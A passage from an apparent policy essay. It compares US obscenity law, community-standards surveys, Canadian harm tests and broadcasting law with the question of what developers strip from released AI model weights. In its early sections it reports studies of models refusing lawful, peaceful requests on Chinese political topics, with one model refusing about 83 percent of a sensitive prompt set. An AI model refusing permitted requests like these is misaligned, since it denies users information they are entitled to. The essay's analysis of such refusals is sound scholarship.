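Governments influence that data too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web text in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people in western China. A developer in California who trains a model on Uyghur web pages will include a lot of state media without intending to. Something similar may explain why GPT-4o did worse on Ko's questions in Chinese than in English, and perhaps also why the American models in Liu's study refused more requests set in China.

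American rules for government purchases are a useful test of this second view because their stated aim is neutrality. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful about facts and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that a neutral model must not favour. Many Americans would not call it a dogma, so even a neutrality rule required the government to decide which opinions count as bias. If a company retrains its only model to win federal contracts, users in other countries get the change too.

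The second view is therefore right that no government or developer has a neutral standard to offer, but that does not make all standards equally acceptable. A company that dislikes the American order can give up federal customers and keep publishing its model, or sell the government a separate version, whereas a company that ignores the Chinese Measures cannot lawfully offer its service to the public in China. The American order also calls for truthful answers to factual questions, while Chinese developers have trained models to avoid or contradict well-documented facts.

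Users abroad can cope with a bias more easily when they can compare models whose developers disagree, as the American developers in Buyl's study do. A national rule biases all of a country's models in the same direction. If a few Chinese companies come to supply most of the world's open models, comparing those models will not reveal what they all leave out.

### Political facts and weapons methods

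If developers may remove knowledge of dangerous viruses for everyone, it is fair to ask why they may not also remove knowledge of the Tiananmen crackdown. Naseh and colleagues distinguish global restrictions, which all major developers apply, as with instructions for making weapons, from local ones, which reflect one developer's policies. But agreement among a few companies is a poor substitute for agreement among the people affected. If every large developer adopted Beijing's position on Taiwan in order to sell in China, the restriction would become global without being any better justified.

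A stronger distinction is that a method for spreading a virus lets someone kill people whatever those people believe, while a true account of a massacre can lead to harm only if readers choose to act on it. Readers may also need the account to judge their government. A government that suppresses it protects itself from criticism, which is a reason to distrust its claim that the public is in danger. Officials gain no such advantage when a developer leaves out the virus method.

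Microsoft applied a version of this distinction when it altered R1. Its stated aim was to "reduce CCP-aligned restrictions and enhance harm protection" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party), and it made both changes in the same round of training.

The Chinese Measures do not draw the line there. Article 4 lists national security and social stability alongside the nation's image, and a government that fears riots can argue that information starts them. Sometimes it does, as when a true report of a killing sets off revenge attacks. Advice on organising a protest is harder to classify than a fact because it is a method that a violent group could use as well as a peaceful one. Liu and colleagues wrote only lawful, peaceful requests, so refusing them is difficult to defend as protection from violence.

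Sorting by topic also works badly. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of them. They concluded that many of the prompts asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese political setting. A history of a state's secret biological weapons programme can contain political facts and a dangerous method. A developer who discards the whole document also loses the record of who ordered the programme and who died from it. Filtering individual words and phrases, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, might remove the laboratory details and keep the rest.

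## Can local obscenity standards govern material that reaches everyone?

When a Chinese company builds Beijing's political rules into a model's weights, users everywhere get one standard. American obscenity law, by contrast, lets people in Memphis and San Francisco judge the same picture differently. Sexual material is obscene, and loses the First Amendment's protection of free speech, if it meets a legal test that asks in part what the average person in a community would think. For more than fifty years, judges have disagreed about how to apply that test when a sender can't control which communities receive the material. Developers who publish model weights can't control which communities receive them either.

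### From the most susceptible reader to the average person

The early test for obscenity came from an 1868 English case, *Regina v. Hicklin*. It let a court judge a book by the effect of isolated passages on the people most easily corrupted. Some American courts adopted the test, which allowed them to find a medical textbook obscene because a single page might excite a schoolboy.

In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court rejected this test because it could suppress legitimate writing about sex. Samuel Roth, a New York publisher, had mailed an obscene book and circulars. The majority upheld his conviction but held that future juries should ask whether the main theme of the whole work would appeal to the "prurient interest" of the average person, judged by contemporary community standards. Prurient interest means, roughly, a shameful or morbid interest in sex.

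The majority did not say how large the community was. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented in Roth's case, thought it mattered greatly whether a state or the federal government imposed a ban. State courts had already disagreed about the same books. New York courts had found Edmund Wilson's *Memoirs of Hecate County* obscene, while a California court acquitted a bookseller who sold it. Harlan could accept one state's unwise ban on *Lady Chatterley's Lover* because other states were still free to allow the book, but he found it intolerable that a federal ban could keep it from everyone in the country.

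### A national standard or a local one

Nico Jacobellis managed a cinema in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, where he showed *Les Amants*, a French film with an explicit love scene in the last reel. The film had played in about 100 of the larger American cities, including Columbus and Toledo, Ohio, but Ohio's courts fined him $2,500. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), six Supreme Court justices voted to overturn his conviction, but no more than two of them agreed on a reason.

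Justice William Brennan, joined only by Justice Arthur Goldberg, argued for a national standard. He reasoned that the Constitution is national, so the limits of free speech should not change at a county line. He also expected local bans to spread, because after a conviction in one town, few sellers elsewhere would risk prosecution to find out whether their own town was more tolerant. Chief Justice Earl Warren replied in dissent that nobody had stated a national standard, and that it was unreasonable to expect local courts to guess one. He accepted that the same material might be obscene in one community and lawful in another.

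Without an agreed test for obscenity, the Supreme Court justices judged books and films themselves. From 1967 they overturned convictions in 31 cases without explanation, whenever at least five of them, each applying a separate test, thought the First Amendment protected the material. Chief Justice Warren Burger later complained that this had made the Court a censorship board for all fifty states, with nobody to review its decisions.

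Burger won a majority for a new test in the Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). Marvin Miller had posted five unrequested brochures for illustrated sex books and a film to a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, where the manager and his mother opened the envelope. A jury convicted Miller after the judge told it to apply the standards of California. By five votes to four, the justices approved the use of a state standard and sent the case back to the Californian courts to reconsider under the new test. Material is obscene only if it meets all three conditions:

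1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest.
2. The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
3. The work as a whole has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Community standards govern the first two conditions, but the Court held in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) that they do not govern the third.

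Burger thought communities should be free to differ because prurience and offensiveness were, in his view, questions of fact, and the country was too big and diverse for a single answer to them. He expected jurors to draw on what they knew of their own community anyway, which would make evidence about a national standard futile. He also saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept public displays that people in Las Vegas or New York tolerate.

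Brennan worried that local standards would frighten sellers, and Burger answered that a national standard suppresses material too. If most of the country finds a magazine obscene, a national ban also takes it away from the places that accept it. This is a good argument for local standards as long as sellers can supply the tolerant places and avoid the others. *Miller* did not test that condition because, as Burger noted, nothing indicated that the brochures had ever left California.

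### Mail, telephones and bulletin boards

The following year's Supreme Court case, *Hamling v. United States* (1974), did involve federal law and the national mail. The defendants had mailed a brochure advertising an illustrated edition of a government report on obscenity. Congress had allowed prosecutors to bring such cases in the district where the sender mailed the material, where it arrived, or any district it passed through. The majority held that jurors in federal trials could also apply the standards of the area they came from. Distributors already faced different obscenity laws in different states, and the majority saw no constitutional objection to similar variation under a federal law.

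Brennan wrote in dissent that national distributors would have to satisfy the standards of "every hamlet into which their goods may wander". He argued that they could not find out what all those standards were, so they would censor themselves, and people in many places would lose access to material that the government had no power to ban there.

A state could not shield its residents from the federal ban on mailing obscene material by permitting such material under its own law. In *Smith v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court considered mailings that had never left Iowa, where state law did not then forbid supplying obscene material to adults. The majority held that the federal ban applied anyway and that a state legislature could not declare what its community's standards were. Iowa's jurors could still acquit, but only case by case. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, preferring a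 uniform standard for a federal crime. He argued that courts could have developed a national standard through consistent use, whereas each local standard depends on who sits on the jury.

Telephone services raised the problem of control more directly, because the customer starts the call. Sable Communications sold recorded sexual messages from California to callers who could be anywhere. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on obscene messages but struck down the ban on indecent ones. Sable complained that the obscenity ban forced it to meet the standards of the least tolerant callers. The majority answered that the company was free to tailor its messages to the communities it chose to serve and was responsible for complying. It could, for example, hire operators to find out where calls came from, and the expense did not make the law unconstitutional.

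Robert and Carleen Thomas ran a computer bulletin board, an early online service, from their home in California. Members paid to download sexual images. Feldman writes in *United States v. Robert Alan Thomas* that applicants had to give an address and telephone number, and that a postal inspector in Memphis, Tennessee, joined after a complaint and downloaded some of the pictures. Federal prosecutors then tried the couple in Tennessee, a state they chose for its conservative standards, according to the civil-liberties lawyer Marjorie Heins (2009).

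The Thomases argued that their community was the people who met online, wherever they lived. The Sixth Circuit (1996), the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, rejected this argument and upheld the convictions. The couple knew where their members lived, so they could have refused passwords to people in stricter places. Mike Godwin had warned in *Virtual Community Standards* that such prosecutions could let a conservative city like Memphis dictate what bulletin boards offered in New York and San Francisco.

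### How the strictest community comes to set the rule

The argument that Brennan and Godwin were making can be set out in five steps:

1. Prosecutors can charge a sender in any place where the material arrives.
2. Jurors in that place apply their own community's standards.
3. The sender cannot keep the material out of particular places, or cannot afford to.
4. To be safe from conviction, the sender must therefore offer only what the strictest community would accept.
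5. Everyone else receives the same restricted selection, so the strictest community's standard becomes a national rule.

In *Roth*, the Supreme Court stopped courts from judging books by their effect on the most easily corrupted reader. If the five steps hold, material that reaches everyone will be judged by the standards of the most easily offended community.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Suppose a country has ten communities of equal size, of which seven would accept magazine A and only three would accept magazine B.

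| Rule | Magazine A | Magazine B |
|---|---|---|
| Local standards, and the seller can choose where to sell | On sale in 7 communities | On sale in 3 |
| One national standard, set by the majority | On sale in 10, including 3 that object | On sale in none |
| Local standards, but the seller cannot choose | On sale in none | On sale in none |

Burger was comparing a national standard with local standards applied by a seller who controls where the material goes. Local standards do well in that comparison because every community gets what it wants. Once the seller loses control over distribution, local standards suppress more than a national standard would.

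The problem grows with the number of communities. The United States has 94 federal judicial districts. If a jury in each district had a 2 percent chance of finding a picture obscene, and the districts' standards were independent, the chance that at least one jury would find it obscene would be 1 − 0.98^94, or about 85 percent. Real communities resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower. But prosecutors can look for the district most likely to convict.

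The strictest community in the country can set the national rule only for sexually explicit material without serious value, because the second and third conditions of the constitutional test in *Miller* protect everything else. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), for example, the Court overturned a local conviction for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream film with some nudity.

### The internet cases

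A majority of the Supreme Court accepted the strictest-community argument in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), as one of several reasons for striking down a law against showing indecent material to minors online. Congress then passed a narrower law, the Child Online Protection Act, which covered commercial websites with material harmful to minors and defined that material partly by community standards. An appeals court blocked it solely because web publishers could not control where people read their pages.

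In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002), eight of the nine justices held that this reason was not enough by itself to invalidate the law. They disagreed about almost everything else:

- Justice Clarence Thomas, with two colleagues, followed *Hamling* and *Sable*. In his view, publishers who send material into a community must obey its standards, and those who want only certain communities to judge them can use a medium that reaches only those communities.
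- Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought local standards could cause real problems online and favoured a national standard for obscenity on the internet.
- Justice Stephen Breyer read the law as already requiring a national standard, since otherwise the most puritan communities could veto what the rest of the country saw.
- Justice Anthony Kennedy, with two colleagues, considered the variation a genuine burden on speech but wanted the lower court to establish first how much material the law covered.
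- Stevens, the only dissenter, would have struck the law down. Community standards had once protected speakers from the most sensitive readers, he argued, but online they expose speakers to the least tolerant communities.

Thomas's reply is reasonable when the sender has a practical way to choose an audience. The couple in California had their members' addresses, and Sable could have screened its callers. But in 2002, someone who put a page on the public web could not reliably keep it out of Tennessee, so Thomas was in effect telling publishers not to use the web. Websites can now usually estimate which state a visitor is in and block visitors from particular states, which brings web publishers closer to Sable's position.

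Email is harder to direct to particular places, because an address seldom reveals where its owner lives. Jeffrey Kilbride and James Schaffer ran a business that sent bulk unsolicited emails, some with explicit pictures advertising sex sites, and drew more than 600,000 complaints. In *United States v. Kilbride* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, counted six justices in *Ashcroft* who had seen serious constitutional problems with local standards online. Five of the six had thought a national standard would probably avoid those problems. The court concluded that juries should apply a national standard when deciding whether email is obscene. It still upheld the convictions, because the law had been too unclear to blame the trial judge for not requiring one.

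Other appeals courts have not followed. In *United States v. Little* (2010), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, declined to adopt a national standard, but its opinion was unpublished and does not bind later courts. The Supreme Court has never resolved the disagreement. The location of the trial therefore determines whether jurors should judge an email by the standards of their own community or those of the whole country.

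A national standard would also fail to make verdicts uniform. Kennedy pointed out in *Ashcroft* that the standard jurors apply would still vary from place to place, because they know their own community better than the nation. A prosecutor who expected a conviction in Memphis under a local standard might reasonably expect one there under a national standard too.

### A national definition in Congress

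Two Republican members of Congress have proposed to write a national definition into law. Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced the *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2025) in May 2025, and Representative Mary Miller of Illinois introduced a companion bill in the House on the same day. It would define a picture or film as obscene if it meets three conditions:

1. Taken as a whole, it appeals to the prurient interest in nudity, sex or excretion.
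2. It shows real or simulated sexual acts or contact, or a lewd display of the genitals, with "the objective intent to arouse, titillate, or gratify" someone's sexual desires.
3. Taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The definition mentions neither community standards nor patent offensiveness. The bill would also broaden an existing offence of sending obscene material by telephone or online by removing the requirement that the sender intend to abuse, threaten or harass someone. The offence could then cover an adult who sends an explicit picture to a willing recipient.

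Sen. Lee's office gives a reason that the judges in *Kilbride* would recognise, which is that the *Miller* test predates the internet and nobody can say which community's standards, or which state's law, should apply to material that anyone can open. But the office also complains that obscenity is difficult to prosecute under the present test. If that is right, the strictest community has not had the power over the internet that we would expect from Brennan's argument. Explicit material is easy to find online in every state because few senders expect prosecution.

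Critics object that the bill would restrict speech nationwide. In *Congress Proposes New Obscenity Definition*, a law firm warns that it would discard decades of precedent and threaten people who create, publish or distribute adult content. The bill's wording supports part of this worry. A picture that the local community does not find patently offensive is not obscene under *Miller*, but it could be under the bill if it is explicit, is meant to arouse and lacks serious value. The national rule could therefore be stricter than any single community's standards. In *Jacobellis*, by contrast, Brennan wanted a national standard to protect a film that one state had banned.

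Congress also cannot take away constitutional protection by redefining a word. A defendant could argue that *Miller* still protects the material, and the Supreme Court would have to abandon part of its own test for the bill to have its full effect. Such a case seems unlikely to arise soon. In mid-2026, LegiList's page on the *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* still listed referral to the Senate's commerce committee as the latest action. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

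### A file that the sender cannot tailor

A developer who publishes weights has less control than any of the senders in these cases. Sable could refuse calls from Tennessee. A developer can also refuse downloads from there, but it can't stop somebody in California from reposting the file. If the developer wants the model to be acceptable everywhere, it must remove whatever the strictest community objects to, and users everywhere else lose it too.

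Justice Thomas's advice to choose another medium is more practical for AI developers than it was for web publishers in 2002, because a developer can offer a hosted service instead of releasing the weights. However, much of the burden would fall on people who need to run the model on their own machines and had no part in the choice.

Developers also face less legal pressure than the Thomases, who went to prison. No obscenity law clearly applies to a file of weights, and the new European and British rules on image generators do not cover nudity in general. A developer who removes all nudity to satisfy the least tolerant users usually does so by choice.

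American obscenity law punishes people for what they have already made or sent. Jurors see the work, must consider it as a whole, and must acquit if it has serious value. The defendant can appeal, and after an acquittal the work can keep circulating. Removing a capability from a model takes effect before any picture exists, so no artist can argue for the value of a drawing the model could not make, and no jury can compare it with the rest of the artist's work. American courts are especially suspicious of government restraints imposed before publication, but the First Amendment does not stop a private company from limiting its own product.

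Obscenity trials also take account of the defendant's conduct, which removing a capability from a model cannot do. Warren wrote in *Roth* that the person was on trial, not the book, and in *Jacobellis* that a legal treatise on pornography could be inoffensive in most settings but obscene if someone displayed it to children.

A community with strict standards has a weaker complaint against an image model than against Miller's brochures. The restaurant manager and his mother had not asked for pictures of sex, and Burger stressed the state's interest in protecting unwilling recipients and children. A model in Memphis produces images only when somebody there asks for them, and an adult who asks for a nude is not an unwilling recipient. People in Memphis can reasonably object if a child asks for a picture of a beach and the model produces nudity, but a filter that is on by default there could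 prevent most of these cases without changing what people in San Francisco can generate.

Justice Harlan tolerated local bans because a neighboring state could decide differently. For users of open weights, the closest equivalent is another developer's model or a copy with the removed capability restored. Downloading one may be easier than it was for a reader in 1957 to cross a state line to buy a novel, but unlike that reader, a user may not know what is missing.

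## Can anyone establish what a community's standards are?

Judges in the American obscenity cases have argued mostly about which community's standards should apply. Whether they choose Memphis, Georgia or the whole country, somebody still has to find out what people there accept. US courts usually leave this to jurors, who often decide without any evidence of what their neighbours think. A developer who wants to respect local standards also has to find out what they are.

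### Jurors as judges of their own community

Prosecutors do not have to prove what a community's standard is. In 1973 and 1974 the Supreme Court held that jurors may rely on what they know of the people around them, and that the prosecution need only show them the film or magazine. The Court reasoned that the materials are the best evidence of what they represent. Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues (1995), in *Discrepancies between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence*, cite a federal appeals court's 1977 reply that jurors can learn from a book what it contains, but not the standards by which they should judge it.

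Defendants in obscenity trials may call expert witnesses on the community's standards, but jurors are free to ignore them. Judges don't have to check what jurors know about those standards. In *Smith v. United States*, the Supreme Court let a trial judge stop the defence from asking prospective jurors how they understood them. The majority compared community standards to "reasonableness", which jurors also apply without defining it.

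The comparison is weak because jurors who must decide whether a driver was careful have seen many people drive, but few jurors have watched their neighbours choose pornography. Research published in 1990 supports this doubt. When researchers asked a random sample of adults about their community's standards for sexual material, the best predictor of each person's answer was that person's own standard.

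In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court limited jurors' power to decide what is offensive. Jenkins managed a cinema in Albany, Georgia, where police seized *Carnal Knowledge*, a film about two college friends and their love affairs. Many critics had listed it among the ten best films of 1971. A jury convicted Jenkins, and he was fined $750 and given 12 months' probation. Georgia argued that the verdict settled the matter because offensiveness is a question of fact for the jury.

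The Supreme Court held that jurors may find only "hard core" sexual conduct patently offensive, and that appeals courts can check whether they have kept to this. An appeals court would have to overturn a conviction for showing a woman with a bare midriff, even if the jury had been unanimous. The justices watched *Carnal Knowledge* themselves and noted that the camera did not focus on the actors' bodies during sex, and that nudity alone was not enough to make the film obscene.

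Jenkins had also testified that the film had played in 29 towns in Georgia and was booked in 50 or 60 more theatres. This was some evidence of what Georgians accepted, but the majority mentioned it only in a footnote. The majority also allowed judges to tell jurors to apply "community standards" without specifying a community, so each juror could have a different place in mind. Justice Brennan objected that nobody could be certain a work was obscene until five justices had said it was.

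### Why serious value is not a local question

In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled that community standards should not decide one part of the obscenity test, whether a work has serious value. Two attendants at adult bookshops had sold magazines to detectives, and the judges at their trials told jurors to assess the magazines' value by the standards of adults in Illinois. The Court held that this was a mistake because a work can deserve protection without majority approval, and its value does not vary from state to state. Jurors should instead ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work as a whole.

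Justice Stevens feared in dissent that jurors would assume most people's view was the reasonable one. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the Court's decision but doubted that reasonable people could settle questions of artistic taste. Even so, the principle is useful for deciding what to remove from a model, because a survey can show how many people a picture offends but not whether doctors or artists have a good reason to make it.

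### Surveys that courts turn away

Offensiveness remains a matter of community opinion, which researchers can measure. Levine and Chao (2026), in *The Empirical Double Standard*, looked for American obscenity cases since 1973 in which courts discussed opinion surveys. They found fewer than thirty, and judges rejected the survey in most. Their search covered published decisions, nearly all from appeals, so it misses trials in which a survey helped win an acquittal.

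| Case | What the defence offered | Why the court rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| *Commonwealth v. Trainor* (Massachusetts, 1978) | A telephone survey of 200 adults in the Boston area | Boston might not represent the state, and the questions were about access to explicit material, not whether it was obscene |
| *Flynt v. State* (Georgia, 1980) | A survey in which 76 of 100 people said standards on nudity and sex had become more accepting | It did not ask about the 11 magazines in the case |
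| *St. John v. N.C. Parole Commission* (federal court, 1991) | A survey that included the shop's own customers | Customers of an adult bookshop do not represent the average person |
| *State v. Midwest Pride IV* (Ohio, 1998) | An opinion poll | It asked about explicit material in general, not the particular work |

Some of these objections are fair, especially the one about customers. But together they require a defendant to survey a representative sample of the whole community about the specific material, and several courts have added that respondents must see the material rather than hear it described by telephone. Illinois courts have been more willing to accept surveys. In 1980 one treated a survey of 770 adults as strong evidence, and observed that a survey may be the only way to prove how acceptable something is, as distinct from how available it is.

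Judges are much less strict about surveys in trademark disputes. They routinely admit surveys on whether shoppers confuse two brands, and they often let the jury decide how much a survey's flaws matter. Levine and Chao attribute the difference to judges' confidence in their own moral intuitions about crime. That fits the opinions they quote, but another possible reason is that a logo is easier to describe in a telephone survey than a pornographic film.

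Defence lawyers have sometimes offered evidence of what residents watch instead of what they say. In an Illinois case that reached an appeals court in 2001, a law clerk had checked video shops in nine cities and found that all nine sold or rented films much like those in the case. The court held that the jury should have seen this evidence, but it called a petition signed by the defendant's customers virtually worthless. In 2000, lawyers for a video-shop owner in Provo, Utah, showed jurors that people in their conservative county were ordering similar films by cable and satellite, and the jury acquitted him. In a 2008 case in Pensacola, Florida, a defence lawyer planned to use Google's statistics to show that residents searched for "orgy" more often than "apple pie".

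Film rental records avoid the problem that people give respectable answers to strangers. But they show what some residents want in private, not what the average resident finds acceptable. A few enthusiasts can account for many rentals, and a person can watch a film and still think it offensive.

Anti-pornography campaigners have treated verdicts as evidence of public opinion. After a jury in Tampa, Florida, convicted a Californian pornographer in 2008, a press release headline from the campaign group Morality in Media (2008) presented the conviction as a sign that most adults reject the spread of such material. But if jurors rely on their own impressions of the community, their verdict shows little more than what 12 people already believed about it.

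### What people in Memphis accepted

In 1990 federal prosecutors charged a Memphis business, Ellwest Stereo Theatres, over three explicit films. The defence paid for a study by Linz and colleagues, who showed residents the actual films to meet the courts' objections. They drew their sample from the five counties that supplied the jurors.

Callers dialled 1,921 numbers at random and completed 496 interviews. About half of those interviewed agreed to take part in a film study, 27 withdrew when they learned that the film might be X-rated, and 123 eventually watched a film. Each watched in a separate room and was paid $30. The researchers randomly assigned 75 of them to one of the three charged films, 25 to an hour of clips from horror films showing violence against women, and 23 to an ordinary Hollywood film. Everyone answered questions before and after watching. A separate telephone survey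 asked 478 residents some of the same questions. The table gives the percentage who answered that the material was acceptable or tolerated.

| Question | Telephone survey | Before watching | After watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit films: acceptable to you that adults can get and watch them? | 57 | 81 | 77 |
| Explicit films: tolerated in your community? | 62 | 79 | 73 |
| Violent films: acceptable to you that adults can get and watch them? | 53 | 79 | 58 |
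| Violent films: tolerated in your community? | 74 | 83 | 87 |

Most viewers accepted the films that prosecutors considered obscene, and few changed their minds after seeing them. On a scale where 8 meant "not acceptable", the explicit films had an average rating of 3.6. But the average rose to about 5.4 when the researchers asked people to imagine the same film with rape and bondage, and to 7.0 when they asked about actors under 18.

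Linz and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that an overwhelming majority tolerated explicit films of consenting adults. The people who agreed to watch were less religious than other residents and more favourable to such films beforehand. The researchers also estimated what acceptance would have been if those who refused to watch had answered too. It lay between 55 and 85 percent under moderate assumptions about how far the refusers differed from the viewers, but could have been as low as 40 percent under extreme ones.

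In the telephone survey, which is less vulnerable to this problem, only 52 percent accepted the depictions of sex themselves. With 478 respondents, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so that figure does not establish a majority. It is safer to conclude that people in the Memphis area were divided, which is still far from the shared disapproval that a conviction presupposes.

The study measured prurient interest, the other part of the test that depends on community standards, less successfully. Only 19 percent of viewers said the explicit film appealed to any shameful or unhealthy interest they might have, while 32 percent thought it would appeal to such an interest in a neighbour. People may be unwilling to admit to one. Their answers also hardly changed when they imagined child actors, which suggests the question did not measure much.

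Acceptance of violent material dropped by 21 points after people saw the clips, although with only 25 viewers the size of the drop is uncertain. A developer who surveys the public about what a model should be able to draw may therefore get a more permissive answer by asking about "graphic violence" in the abstract than by showing examples. Developers may also be concentrating on the wrong material. The LAION classifier behind Stable Diffusion 2.0 classified pictures by sexual content but not by violence.

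### Guessing what the neighbours think

After watching the violent clips, 58 percent of viewers found it acceptable for adults to see them, but 87 percent thought their community tolerated them. Linz and colleagues had expected such a gap, because video shops displayed horror films openly and without prosecution, and people might reasonably infer that their neighbours didn't mind.

In an earlier study in Charlotte, North Carolina, the team found the opposite error for explicit films. Many more residents said that they personally should be allowed to see the films than said that the community tolerated them. There had been several well-publicised obscenity arrests and a trial with guilty verdicts in Charlotte in the previous two years, and the researchers suggest that people took these as a sign of public disapproval. They call this "prosecution-induced intolerance". If they are right, each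 conviction makes the next jury more likely to think the community is intolerant, whatever residents privately believe.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. In Memphis, where prosecutors had also brought charges, people's own acceptance of the explicit films (77 percent) was close to their estimate of the community's tolerance (73 percent). The Memphis questions also used "acceptable" for the person's own view and "tolerated" for the community's, and people may tolerate things they do not find acceptable. Even so, the two studies give reason to doubt that jurors, or the people who label a developer's training data, can reliably report opinions other than their own.

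### Proving that communities differ

The photographer Barbara Nitke published pictures on her website of adults engaged in sexual activities. With the National Coalition for Sexual Freedom, she challenged the federal ban on obscene material online, arguing that the threat of prosecution in stricter places would make publishers censor themselves everywhere. In *Nitke v. Gonzales* (2005), three federal judges in New York rejected the challenge because she had not shown how much standards varied, or how much material without clear serious value would be lawful in some communities and obscene in others. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2006 without comment.

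A prosecutor can thus win a conviction without evidence of even one community's standard. Nitke needed evidence about many communities because she wanted the court to strike down a law for everyone, which requires proof that the law suppresses a substantial amount of protected speech. Gathering that proof would have been extremely expensive. Repeating the Memphis study in each of the 94 federal districts would take about 180,000 telephone calls and still cover only three films.

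American communities may disagree, but her failure means that the strictest-community argument still lacks a good measurement of how far apart they are.

### Whether there is a standard to find

Better surveys would not help if a community had no single standard. Fix (2016), in *A Universal Standard for Obscenity?*, questions whether communities have a consensus view and whether jurors could apply one. Alan Miller goes further in *The Problem of Obscenity*. He uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's judgements into one, and sets out conditions that a community standard ought to meet. He concludes that such standards "do not and cannot exist".

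A simple invented example, which is not Miller's, shows how combining judgements can go wrong. A picture without serious value is obscene only if it both appeals to prurient interest and is patently offensive. Suppose a town consists of three groups of equal size:

| Group | Appeals to prurient interest? | Patently offensive? | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
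| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If a court asks the town about each condition separately, the picture is obscene, but if it asks for an overall judgement, two thirds of the town would acquit. The townspeople hold the same opinions either way, so the choice of question decides the case. Anyone who rejects one of the starting conditions of a proof like Miller's can reject its conclusion, and courts also use many concepts that no formula captures. But someone who claims to apply "the community's standard" should be able to explain how they combined its members' views.

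### Canada's move from tolerance to harm

Canadian courts used to judge obscenity by a single national standard, based on what Canadians would tolerate other Canadians seeing. In *R. v. Butler* (1992), a case about a Winnipeg shop that sold and rented explicit videos, the Supreme Court of Canada kept this test but tied it to harm. The greater the risk that material would lead people to mistreat others, particularly women, the less the community would tolerate it. Material that combined sex with violence would almost always be obscene, and depictions of degrading sex would be if the risk of harm was substantial. Other sexually explicit material would generally be lawful unless the makers had used children.

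Judges still had to declare what Canadians would tolerate, usually without evidence. The court gave up the attempt in *R. v. Labaye* (2005), which concerned a private club in Montreal where members had group sex. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin asked who "the community" was in a country whose people hold divergent views, and how anyone could know what it would tolerate if it had never considered the conduct in question. Under the majority's new test for criminal indecency, which drew on *Butler*, prosecutors must prove two things:

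1. The conduct causes harm, or a significant risk of harm, to a value that the constitution or a similar fundamental law recognises. Examples are interfering with the liberty of unwilling onlookers, encouraging antisocial behaviour, and injuring participants.
2. The harm is serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society.

The majority acquitted the club's owner because the members were adults who had chosen to take part behind closed doors. Two justices dissented, objecting that the majority had discarded an established test and left too little room for social morality where nobody could prove serious harm. The new test still leaves judges discretion, since they must decide how much harm a society can bear.

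A harm test gives the two sides something to prove, because evidence can show whether a practice injures people even where opinion about it is divided. For image models, the test would provide a strong reason to prevent fake nudes of real people, who suffer whatever the local attitude to nudity, but little reason to remove the ability to produce life drawings.

### Rankings across countries

If residents of five Tennessee counties disagree about explicit films, people in different countries might be expected to disagree more. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries about how severe they considered different kinds of harmful content (*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, 2021). In every country, perceived severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, so people considered the worst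 kinds far more serious than those in the middle. But the ranking of the kinds varied significantly between countries.

The sample averages only 212 people per country, and internet users may not represent everyone a country's rules affect. The survey also asked about social media content, whereas removing a capability from a model takes away its good uses along with its bad ones. Even so, the result is awkward for a developer who hopes to release one model that reflects a worldwide consensus. People in all eight countries agreed that some content is much worse than the rest, but the developer also needs them to agree on which content is worse.

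## Did broadcasting law restrict content at the source or at the receiver?

People in eight countries ranked harmful content differently, yet a developer who publishes weights has to choose one standard for all of them. American broadcasting regulators have had a similar problem since 1927, because a station sends the same programme to every home in range. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the country's radio and television stations, has restricted what stations send out, and lawmakers have helped households block what they don't want. In a 2000 case about cable television, the Supreme Court preferred blocking wherever it works.

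### Scarce frequencies

American courts have long let the government regulate broadcasters in ways they would not allow for newspapers. One justification, the shortage of frequencies, comes from the Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). In November 1964 a Pennsylvania radio station carried a talk in which the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about the politician Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time, and the Supreme Court upheld the order.

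In Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC (1969), the US Supreme Court reasoned that two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so if 100 people want licences and there are only 10 frequencies, the government has to turn 90 of them away. The Court concluded that the 10 who get licences hold them partly on behalf of everyone else, and that the government may therefore require them to carry views they dislike.

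This argument gives little support for removing capabilities from AI models. The FCC had ordered the station to add a speaker rather than drop one. One developer releasing its weights does not stop another from doing the same. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, but the justices did not rely on that kind of limit. They accepted that many people lacked the equipment and know-how to broadcast, but based their decision on the interference that would remain even if everyone had both.

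The closest parallel is the justices' worry that a few station owners would give airtime only to people they agreed with. Users could make a similar complaint if a handful of developers supplied all the good models and removed the same capabilities from them.

### Intrusion into the home

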